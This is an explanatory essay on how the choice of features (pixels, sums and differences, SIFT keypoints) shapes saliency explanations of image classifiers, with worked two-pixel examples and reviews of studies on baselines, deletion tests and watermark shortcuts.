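# Choosing the features for a saliency explanation: pixels, SIFT and other decompositions

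## How the choice of features enters a saliency explanation

A saliency explanation is a set of scores for how much each part of one input mattered to a model's output. The parts are called features, and a feature's score is its attribution. For an image classifier, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map, in which the brightest areas mattered most. People use these maps to check whether a network that labels a photograph "cow" relied on the animal or on the grass behind it, or to show a doctor which region of a scan led to a diagnosis.

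Before anyone can score the features of an input, someone has to choose how to divide the input into features. Any such division is a decomposition. The default is to use pixels. An alternative is the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), a hand-designed procedure that finds distinctive points in an image and describes the pattern around each. Other researchers cut the image into segments, split it into waves of different frequencies, or use patterns from inside the network itself. Pixels and SIFT are close to opposite ends of this range of decompositions. Pixels keep everything in the image, but hardly any pixel means much alone. SIFT picks out structure that a person can recognise, but it discards part of the image.

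Most of the literature takes the choice of features as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and list five choices that determine an attribution: the meaning of a missing feature, the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, the perturbations that count as nearby, and the quantity to conserve while passing credit back through a network. All five come after the input has been written as features 1 to d, which is itself a choice. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, criticize earlier work for overlooking it, and *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) still describes explanations outside the model's own input domain as the smaller body of work. The consequences of this choice are mostly arithmetic, and an image with two pixels is enough to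 show them.

### Scores for a list of numbers

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, x. The images in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) are 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so x has 150,528 entries. The classifier is a function f that turns x into one number, the score for a class such as "cow". A network that scores a thousand classes is equivalent to a thousand such functions, and an explanation concerns one of them.

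The gradient of f is a list of slopes, one for each entry of the input. The slope for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output rises as xᵢ rises while every other entry stays fixed. Because there is one slope per entry, the gradient can be shown as a picture the same size as the image. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* credits Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman with this method, one of the first for scoring pixels. The condition that every other entry stays fixed will be important later.

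A slope measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In a linear model, such as a credit score that adds up weighted facts about an applicant, people who debug a prediction multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature, because the product is the amount that the term adds. The gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out. This leads to gradient times input:

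score of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate may be inaccurate, and the interpretation assumes that zero represents the feature's absence. The value that represents absence is called the baseline, and for object recognition it is commonly a black image.

The estimate can fail badly when a function flattens out. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero as well, even though setting the feature to zero would wipe out the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, takes the slope at every point on the way, and multiplies the average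 slope by the distance covered:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, as it should be. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output minus its output at the baseline. This holds because the output changes at each point on the path at a rate equal to the sum, over features, of the slope times the feature's total change from baseline to input. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total change in output. Gradient times input is complete only for linear models. For f = x₁x₂ at x = (3, 2), the slopes are 2 and 3, so gradient times input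 gives 6 and 6, a total of 12, which is twice the actual output. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives 3 and 3, which add up to the output of 6.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey compute attributions for the same product at x = (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives nothing and the second receives everything. Both answers are correct. In the second case, x₁ is already present in the baseline, so only x₂ changes. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a saliency map.

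### Changing the features

A saliency explanation can also score features other than pixels, each a weighted sum of pixel values. These features can be written as z = Wx, where x is the vector of pixel values and W is a square matrix of weights. If W is invertible, x = W⁻¹z recovers every pixel exactly, and the new features form a basis in the strict sense, meaning a set of fixed patterns whose weighted sum rebuilds the input in only one way. In the pixel basis, each pattern is a single lit pixel.

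The model still takes pixels. As a function of the new features it is therefore F(z) = f(W⁻¹z): rebuild the image, then run the network. This is more than notation, since Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, do exactly this by attaching the inverse transform to the front of a trained network, with no retraining. The chain rule then gives the gradient in the new features:

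∇F(z) = W⁻ᵀ ∇f(x)

Here W⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose, the matrix that results from inverting W and swapping its rows with its columns. Kasmi and colleagues apply the same rule to wavelets, which are small localised waves. Summing gradient times input over the new features gives

zᵀ∇F(z) = (Wx)ᵀ W⁻ᵀ ∇f(x) = xᵀ Wᵀ W⁻ᵀ ∇f(x) = xᵀ∇f(x)

because Wᵀ and W⁻ᵀ cancel. The total is the same in every basis. Nothing in the algebra protects the individual terms, and in general they change, along with their ranking.

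The same argument applies to Integrated Gradients, with x − x′ in place of x and the gradient's average along the path in place of the gradient. It still works because a linear W maps a straight line to another straight line. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend this to any invertible, differentiable transform, including those with complex-valued outputs such as the Fourier transform, and prove that completeness still holds. They conclude that choosing the domain of the explanation is part of the task and has no default answer.

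Here is the smallest example. An image has two pixels with values x = (3, 2), and the new features are the sum and the difference of the pixels, each divided by √2 so that the patterns have length one:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = 5/√2

z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = 1/√2

These two patterns are orthonormal (length one and at right angles), so W⁻ᵀ is just W. The first model is f = x₁ − x₂, a crude edge detector. Its slopes in pixels are 1 and −1, so the pixel scores are 3 and −2. In the new features, f equals √2 z₂, so the slopes are 0 and √2, and the scores are 0 for the sum and 1 for the difference. Both pairs of scores add up to the output, 1.

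The second model, g = x₁, depends only on the first pixel. Its pixel scores are 3 and 0. In the new features, g equals (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and the scores are 2.5 for the sum and 0.5 for the difference. The third and last model in the table, s = x₁ + x₂, measures brightness.

| Model | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ − x₂ | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g = x₁ | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
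| s = x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For f, the sum and difference give the short explanation and the pixels give the long one. For g it is the other way round. So no basis is simplest for every model, and an argument that wavelets or frequencies are the right features has to be an argument about a particular kind of model and data. (Some methods accept this and compute their directions from the model's own gradients.)

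Replacing gradient times input, a crude rule, with a more sophisticated one that has the same properties cannot remove the disagreement. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that an attribution method equals gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder, if it is complete, gives zero to features the model ignores, and respects weighted sums of models. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature bounds the remainder, so the remainder is zero for a linear model such as f. With a zero baseline, every method that meets these conditions must therefore give f the scores 3 and −2 in pixels and 0 and 1 in sums and differences.

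In a non-linear model, whether features interact depends partly on the basis. The product x₁x₂ looks like a pure interaction between pixels, since neither contributes anything without the other, and Integrated Gradients splits the output of 6 evenly between them. In the new features, the same product is z₁²/2 − z₂²/2, which has two separate terms with no interaction between them, and their attributions are 6.25 and −0.25.

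A feature's score can change even when the feature itself does not. Suppose we keep x₁ and replace only the second pixel with the difference d = x₁ − x₂. The edge detector is now f = d, so d scores 1 and x₁ scores 0, although x₁ scored 3 before, with the same value in the same image and model. The score changes because it depends on what happens when x₁ changes and the other features stay fixed. With d fixed, raising x₁ means raising x₂ by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged. A pixel's importance is therefore defined only relative to the other features in the set.

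Changing units has a much milder effect. If x₁ is measured in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 30 instead of 3. Each new unit moves the output a tenth as far, so the slope drops from 1 to 0.1. The plain gradients of the two pixels were equal in size, but now the second pixel looks ten times as important as the first, only because the unit changed. Gradient times input is still 30 × 0.1 = 3.

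*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) formalizes this as affine scale invariance, the requirement that a feature's attribution not depend on its units or zero point. A temperature, for example, should receive the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that Integrated Gradients meets this requirement if the baseline is converted in the same way as the input. Gradient times input is unaffected by a change of units, but it does depend on the zero point. If the zero of x₁ moves up by one, its value and its score both fall from 3 to 2. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this effect on image networks. Affine scale invariance covers only changes to one feature at a time, so attributions can still change when features are combined into sums and differences.

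### Descriptions that lose information

Everything so far relied on W having an inverse, but SIFT has none. It keeps a summary of the brightness pattern around selected points and discards the rest, so many different images can share one description. F(z) = f(W⁻¹z) is then undefined, because there is no single image to rebuild and give to the network. Kechris and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover representations without an inverse.

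How much does this cost? Let h(x) be the lossy description, and let e be any rule whatever that takes h(x) and returns a prediction of f(x). It could be a sum of feature scores, a lookup table or another neural network. Sort all possible inputs into groups that share the same h. Within a group, e has to give the same answer every time, while f may vary. The mean squared error of e then splits into two parts:

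E[(f(x) − e(h(x)))²] = E[Var(f(x) | h(x))] + E[(m(h(x)) − e(h(x)))²]

Here m(h) is the average of f within a group. There is no cross term because deviations from a group's average cancel out within the group. The first part does not depend on e. The second part is never negative, and it is zero when e returns the group average. So no explanation in terms of h can have a mean squared error below the average variance of f among inputs that share h. Neither more data nor a better method of fitting e will lower this bound.

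In another two-pixel example, let h keep only |x₁ − x₂|, the strength of the edge without its direction, and let the images (3, 2) and (2, 3) be equally likely. Both have h = 1, so the explanation must give them the same value. The edge detector f gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The best single guess is 0, which is off by 1 on each image, for a mean squared error of 1. Guessing 1 would be exactly right on the first image but off by 2 on the second, for a mean squared error of 2.

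The floor depends on the model as well as on the description. For a model that computes (x₁ − x₂)², the same h loses nothing the model uses, so the floor is zero. For g = x₁, the two outputs are 3 and 2, the best guess is 2.5, and the floor is 0.25. A lossy description is therefore a problem only if the model uses the residual, which is the information the description dropped. For a deep network, nobody knows in advance whether it does.

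A researcher can also use SIFT keypoints only to mark locations on the image, then cover the pixels at those locations and record how the network's output changes. The network still receives real pixels, so the scores measure its actual response. But each score reflects everything that was covered, which includes more information than the SIFT description of that spot.

Describing data in a way that loses information can also change the ranking of features in ordinary data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, study SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which features could be added. They took one person from a US census dataset and a classifier that predicts income. With exact ages, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. When they grouped age into twelve ranges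 of equal width and kept the person's other features, the classifier and the SHAP explainer the same, age fell to fifth place.

Take a hypothetical loan applicant aged 30, in a dataset where few people are that young. SHAP gives "30" a large score because it is unusual, and "below 50" a small one because it describes nearly everyone. In other cases, Hwang and colleagues found that age shifted by up to 20 places in the importance ranking, and that merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could bring the importance of race to nearly zero. They reasonably worry that a lender could choose the grouping to hide discrimination. An analyst who groups ages out of habit also gets the same misleading ranking, without meaning to.

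### Fidelity is one thing and readability another

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Readability is how easily a person can understand the explanation and connect it with something familiar. Two explanations can be equal in one and differ in the other. For the edge detector, the pixel scores (3, −2) and the sum-and-difference scores (0, 1) have the same fidelity, since both account for the output exactly, but the second pair is easier to read, at least for someone who knows what an edge is. The description |x₁ − x₂| is just as easy to read as the second pair, but it has lower fidelity because it loses the sign of the output.

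A readable saliency map is easy to mistake for a good explanation. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen domain can still produce clean-looking maps, which may mislead. Molnar's *Saliency Maps* argues that because explanations have no ground truth, a reader can reject only those that obviously make no sense, and even then without much confidence.

Boxes that people draw around objects are a poor substitute for ground truth, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) explain in *RISE*. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is right about the classifier but is marked wrong when compared with a box around the car. They proposed two tests that don't use human annotations. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the class probability as it falls. A steep fall, and so a small area under the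 curve, counts in the explanation's favour. The insertion test starts from an image without the details and adds pixels in the same order, so a fast rise and a large area count in its favour.

The deletion and insertion tests also need a baseline to replace missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon.

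In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test for more than 15 attribution methods on one standard image network and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement value. They showed that the problem occurs even in linear models. If deletion means setting a feature to zero, the output changes by coefficient times value, so gradient times input gives the best possible order. If deletion means adding random noise, the expected change doesn't depend on the feature's value, so the plain gradient is best. Insertion rankings were steadier, but for a bad reason: 80% of the insertion score accumulates on images far from anything in the training data.

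The choice of features also matters here because it determines what a deletion does to the image. In the earlier example of the edge detector applied to (3, 2), deleting the top-scoring pixel gives (0, 2), a black pixel beside a lit one. This is a stronger edge than the original, and the output changes from 1 to −2. Deleting the difference feature gives (2.5, 2.5), a flat patch with no edge, and the output goes to 0. If a deletion is meant to remove the evidence for an edge, only the second one does so. For g = x₁, pixels would again be the better choice.

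Deletion scores are hard to compare across decompositions. Kechris and colleagues tested a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequency features changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. Some of that gap probably comes from the signal rather than the quality of the scores, because a heartbeat is nearly periodic. A few frequencies carry much of the signal, while 3% of the time points carry only a small share. The result is good evidence that frequencies are a compact way to explain this network's estimates, but weaker evidence that the frequency scores are more accurate than the time scores.

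A second test in the same work is better controlled because it compares features within one decomposition. The model detects seizures from brain recordings, which the researchers first separated into independent sources. Keeping only the top-ranked source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for keeping only a random one.

### Where a model looks and what it responds to there

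Because a pixel is a position, pixel scores show where in the image the model found its evidence, but not what it responded to there. *RISE* includes a photograph of several sheep that a network partly labels "cow". The map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, which is plausible. But the animal's colour, its outline and the texture of its wool all occupy the same pixels, so the map alone cannot separate them, and attributing the label to colour is the viewer's inference.

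In the two-pixel example, the edge detector f has pixel scores of 3 and −2, and the brightness meter s has scores of 3 and 2. Many saliency maps show only the size of a score and drop its sign, which makes these two maps identical even though f responds to contrast and s to total light. With the signs included, a careful reader could tell the two models apart, but could not realistically read contrast from the pattern of signs in a photograph with 150,528 entries. If the features are instead the sum and difference of the two pixels, f has a nonzero score only for the difference and s only for the sum, so the two maps do not overlap.

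Kasmi and colleagues make this distinction their main argument for replacing pixels, and say that wavelet scores capture both the "where" and the "what". A feature that spans several pixels can represent a pattern, but that span also makes its position less exact. A single frequency is the limiting case. Its pattern covers the whole image, so its score identifies what the model responded to but gives no position.

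## Pixels: complete information in units that mean little alone

Pixels became the default features because they are what an image classifier receives. Scoring them doesn't require choosing a transform or drawing borders, and they leave out nothing in the image. Each number also has a plain meaning, which is the amount of red, green or blue at one position. A network's output values are just as clear, since each is the probability of a named class, but the thousands of numbers in between come without labels. Chris Olah and colleagues, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), think this difference is why so much research concentrates on a network's input and output.

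Pixel scores are also easy to display. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), people can read scores as a heatmap only at the input or in the first few layers of a network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, also lists speed and fine resolution as strengths of saliency maps.

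### Neighbours, brightness and contrast

Olah and colleagues doubt that single pixels are the right units. They argue that a pixel's meaning depends on other pixels, changes with simple adjustments to brightness or contrast, and is far removed from an idea such as "labrador".

A mid-grey pixel may belong to a dog's nose, a wet road or a shadow, and only the surrounding pixels show which. A network combines neighbouring pixels from its first layer on, so one pixel's score mixes its roles in all the patterns that include it.

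The trouble with brightness appears even in a two-pixel image. The edge detector f = x₁ − x₂, applied to (3, 2), has an output of 1 and pixel scores of 3 and −2. Brightening both pixels by 1 gives (4, 3), which leaves the output at 1 but changes the scores to 4 and −3. Doubling the original image's contrast, by moving each pixel twice as far from their average of 2.5, gives (3.5, 1.5). The output doubles to 2, but the scores become 3.5 and −1.5, so one grows in magnitude and the other shrinks. With the sum and difference of the pixels as features, the difference scores 1 in the original, 1 after brightening and 2 after the contrast change, while the sum always scores 0.

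The pixel scores are still correct. They always add up to the output, and compared with a black baseline, the first pixel contributes 4 to the output for the brighter image. But the map is harder to interpret, because it changes even though the model's response to the edge does not.

### Moving the zero point

A pixel's value depends on which shade is assigned zero. One program stores black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores black as −1 and white as 0. A network can do the same job under either convention, and *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in an experiment.

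A unit in the first layer of a network computes wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant called the bias. Suppose we add a fixed image m to every input and change the bias to b − wᵀm. The unit then computes

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

which is what it computed before. Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the original network and its altered twin agree on every image. Their gradients agree as well.

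Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and made a twin that takes the same images with values from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different maps. So did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the layers. Gradient times input gives a score of 0 to any pixel whose value is 0. In the first network the background is 0, so only the strokes of the digit can receive a score. In the twin a full-strength stroke is 0, so the score moves to the background.

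The shift need not be uniform. The researchers took one digit x and a hand-drawn cat ŝ, and solved for the shift that would turn the explanation into the cat:

m = ŝ / ∇f(x) − x

with the division done entry by entry. Multiplying the gradient by the shifted input x + m gives ŝ exactly. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and a cat still appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, a method that takes its reference point from how the training data vary and so absorbs the shift. The cat had no influence on the classification, because the changed bias cancels it.

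Geometrically, the experiment moves the origin of the coordinates. The patterns of the pixel basis stay the same, and only the point from which each value counts has moved. So there is a simple reply, which is to move the baseline too:

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

Integrated Gradients then gives the same attributions for both networks. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* calls this property affine scale invariance. For the cat, the twin encodes an empty image as a faint picture of the cat, so that picture is its correct baseline. The experiment's "black" baseline was a uniform image at the lowest pixel value, which is correct for a uniform shift but wrong here.

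Kindermans and colleagues concede part of this. They write that normalising the data (putting them on a standard scale) in a way that undoes the shift would rescue many of the methods, but that it repairs only one transformation at a time. The reply does seem to settle this case, because the cat appears only if someone changes what the numbers mean and leaves the baseline alone. But that mistake is easy to make. Many image pipelines subtract an average colour before passing the picture to the network, and a baseline of zeros then represents that average colour instead of black. A stray cat in a heatmap is obvious, but the same error in an explanation of a sound recording could go unnoticed.

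The choice of features affects how sensitive an explanation is to a uniform shift in pixel values. Such a shift changes every pixel value but not the differences between pixels, so a difference of zero means "no contrast" before and after the shift.

The zero point of the output is arbitrary too, and no choice of features changes that. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with a formula that depends only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g(x) to the gradient of each logit. Since g can be any function, the gradient map of a single logit can look like anything.

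Subtracting one logit from another removes g. The explanation then answers a comparative question, such as "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) says that users often have such questions and that most saliency methods were not designed to answer them.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Kindermans and colleagues deliberately altered a network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) instead tested ordinarily trained networks to find out whether a high score on a visible object is evidence that the network learned to use that object. They questioned a well-known success of saliency maps, the discovery that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's copyright tag.

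The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of the training data, and 25 networks were trained on each. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent logo near the top as a watermark, which helped to tell the two apart. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it. The third version had no watermarks.

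The confounded networks relied on the watermark as a shortcut. Their score, the probability that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but only 0.79 when the watermarks were balanced. Guessing would score 0.5. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on every test set. A map that reveals what a network has learned should therefore differ between the two groups.

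To check, Clark and colleagues ran every network on each test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average size of the scores on the watermark's pixels by the average size over the whole image. A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels matter no more than the average pixel. Without the watermark, that area scored close to 1. With it, the value was around 2 whichever version of the data the network had trained on. These are the averages for watermarked cats, with two variants of LRP and two further methods that work back from the output, Deconvolution and Gradient SHAP:

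| Watermarks in training | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| None | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether a network's training data had been confounded or balanced explained at most 3%.

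Clark and colleagues had set out several possible explanations in advance. If scores followed useful information, the confounded networks should score well above the others, but they don't. A network might also use a watermark unrelated to the class to subtract its brightness from the animal underneath. In that case the balanced networks should score higher than those trained without watermarks, but they score lower. Novelty would explain the high values in the bottom row, but not those in the other two. In all three rows, the test image contains a conspicuous object. A simple edge filter, which involves no network, gives 1.79 on the same cats. The researchers therefore concluded that visual prominence drove the scores more than anything the networks had learned.

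They don't rule out the alternatives entirely. The confounded networks scored slightly but consistently higher than the balanced ones, and novelty clearly contributed. They tested one standard type of network with default settings, and did not control for other content in the pictures, such as the animals themselves, that might have scored just as highly.

In a second run that helps to explain the result, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour code so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks, which performed just as well. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the scores in its area, as it did with Integrated Gradients for the networks trained on images with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra weight.

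Inverting the code replaces x with 1 − x, which moves the zero point from black to white. A pale watermark is far from zero in the original code but close to zero in the inverted one. So for at least some of the methods, "prominence" seems to be largely distance from the baseline, the same weakness that produced the cat.

The two-pixel edge detector reproduces the effect. If a watermark brightens both pixels of (3, 2) by 1, the detector's output stays at 1, but the sizes of the pixel scores rise from 3 and 2 to 4 and 3. The two increases have opposite signs, so they cancel only if the signs are kept, and Clark and colleagues dropped the signs, as many saliency maps do. The score for the difference between the pixels would not have changed. Clark and colleagues did not try contrast features on real networks, where such features might still fail the test.

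A high score on the watermark can also be correct. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the unfamiliar logo disturbed their output. A map that highlights the logo may be accurate about the computation but useless as a guide to what the network learned. I therefore read the study as strong evidence against diagnosing a shortcut from a single map, and as weaker evidence that the maps lack fidelity. The first finding alone is a serious problem for most users, because they make saliency maps in large part to find shortcuts.

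Changing the colour features did not remove the effect. In a companion experiment on photographs of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue, and made lightness the misleading clue. The confounded networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the clue stopped working. Yet for every method except Deconvolution, lightness received a larger share of the score in brighter test images, whichever data the network had trained on.

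### Filling in deleted pixels

Deletion tests check a map against the network itself, but their results depend on what replaces each deleted pixel. Replacing the first pixel of (3, 2) with black lowers the edge detector's output by 3, while replacing the second with black raises it by 2. On this evidence, the first pixel supports the edge and the second opposes it. Replacing each pixel with a copy of its neighbour instead gives the images (2, 2) and (3, 3). The output falls by 1 both times, so by this test the two pixels support the edge equally.

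The instability that Picard and colleagues found in deletion rankings is the same problem on a large scale. They compared 11 fills on more than 2,000 photographs, including random noise, single values such as black or the mean, shuffled pixels from the same area, and versions that kept part of the image's frequency content. They wanted a fill that removes information but leaves an image resembling the network's training data, and no existing fill did both. Fills that removed information better produced images less like the training data.

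This trade-off is hard to avoid with pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a fill that blends in restores much of the deleted information, while one that doesn't creates a new edge.

Filling removed pixels with realistic content from a generative model can restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The deletion test removes the snow first, but the generative model paints more snow because the rest of the scene is snowy. Plain fills are not neutral either, since the network confidently predicted a class in most cases when given an image made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that brings the network's activity just before the final layer to zero. Using this image as the fill removed more information than the other fills for a given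 amount of strangeness, but a separate image has to be computed for each network.

Elisha and colleagues found that the choice of fill mattered less. They evaluated ten saliency methods by blacking out pixels, repeated the work with blurring, noise and other fills, and report that the trends stayed the same. This is compatible with the other result if the broad pattern holds while methods with similar scores swap ranks, but it suggests that the instability depends on the methods and measures being compared.

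Researchers still rely on these tests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses two fills, the mean colour and an estimate from the surrounding image, which is a sensible precaution. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion scores, so the fill affects the explanations as well as their scores. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that a change in a logit may come from the arbitrary function g, so anyone running a deletion test should record the change in probability or accuracy instead.

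### Locating the evidence

A single saliency map mixes an object's prominence in the image with its importance to the network. Comparing several networks' maps of the same images can separate the two, because the object is equally prominent for every network. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed a method along these lines in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond, so gender was an easy shortcut for predicting hair colour. They trained a second network to recognise blond hair on more balanced data, and a third to recognise gender.

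They then divided the images into blocks, averaged the scores within each block, and ranked each network's blocks by importance. After controlling for the balanced network's ranking, the rankings of the first and third networks still had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.97. As the researchers added more blond men and non-blond women to the training data, the correlation fell and eventually turned negative. So the maps did contain information about what the network had learned. This fits the small, consistent gap between confounded and balanced networks in the watermark study, which is hard to see in one picture but can show up over a thousand.

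The units in this case were much larger than pixels, because Achara and colleagues mostly used Grad-CAM. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients, adds them up and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image. The comparison also requires the images to line up, as portraits and chest X-rays roughly do, unlike holiday photographs.

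Saliency maps have a mixed record at finding small objects. *EIS IV a spotlight on feature attribution saliency*, an online essay, discusses a benchmark in which methods had to locate triggers that researchers had planted in images to control a network's answer. Only one method, a fairly simple one from 2013, consistently did better than a blank map. The essay notes that a map can point a person to a trigger without covering all of it, but also that highlighting a single correct pixel would be enough to beat a blank map.

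Locating a suspicious region is often enough if someone then tests it. *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) does both for a network that identifies types of shot from video. The maps for twenty clips mainly highlighted the shooter and the net, and in three-point shots they also highlighted the crowd more weakly. The researchers then blurred a region that recurred in the maps and measured the change in the network's accuracy, which suggested that the network relied on that region.

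## SIFT keypoints as a guide to what matters in an image

Researchers can also find regions worth testing without using the network. SIFT marks places with distinctive structure, such as an animal's eye or the corner of a window, and gives each one a position and a size. A few hundred such places make a much shorter list than 150,528 pixel values, and a person can look at each one and see what is there.

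Lowe designed SIFT, described in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004), to recognise the same object in two photographs taken from different distances, at different angles and in different light. Features that changed with the light would fail to match, so Lowe removed the influence of lighting. However, the network being explained may well use information about lighting.

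### From a photograph to a list of keypoints

SIFT starts by searching for blobs, areas lighter or darker than their surroundings, at every size. The program blurs the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve G of width σ:

L(x, y, σ) = G(x, y, σ) ∗ I(x, y)

Here I is the brightness of the image and ∗ stands for the averaging. The program then blurs the image a little more, by a factor k, and subtracts one result from the other:

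D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

In a flat area the two averages are equal, so D is zero. At the centre of a white disc on a black background, the wider blur mixes in more black than the narrower one. D is strongest there when the blur roughly matches the size of the disc, so the blur that gives the strongest difference can be used to measure a blob's size.

Lowe uses three steps for each doubling of σ, so k is the cube root of 2. A point becomes a candidate only if its value of D is higher than all 26 neighbouring values or lower than all of them. Eight of these neighbours surround the point at the same blur level, and nine lie in each of the two adjacent levels.

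The program then fits a curved surface to the values around each candidate to locate the keypoint to a fraction of a pixel. It discards candidates where the magnitude of D is below 0.03, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, because noise could have produced them. It also discards points along edges, because D curves sharply across a straight edge but hardly changes along it, so a little noise can move the point far along the edge. The program keeps a candidate only if its larger curvature is at most ten times the smaller. In a photograph of 233 by 189 pixels, Lowe found 832 candidates. The contrast test left 729, and the edge test left 536.

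SIFT's edge test suits matching better than explanation, because it can leave the long straight sides of a bottle without keypoints even if a network recognises bottles by them.

Next, the program gives each keypoint an orientation. It measures the brightness gradient at nearby pixels, which is the direction and steepness of the change in brightness there. This is unrelated to the gradient of a network's output. The program sorts the gradients into 36 directions and takes the strongest as the keypoint's orientation. If another peak is at least 80% as strong, the program creates a second keypoint at the same spot with that peak's orientation. This happens at about 15% of points.

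### The descriptor and what it leaves out

The descriptor summarises the pattern around the keypoint. The program measures the brightness gradient at 16 by 16 sample points, on a grid scaled and rotated to fit the keypoint. It groups the samples into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and adds up the gradient strength in eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers. The program then scales the list to length one, caps each number at 0.2 so that no strong edge dominates, and scales the list again. Lowe chose the 4 by 4 grid by experiment. Coarser grids made different patches harder to tell apart, and finer ones were more sensitive to distortion in difficult cases.

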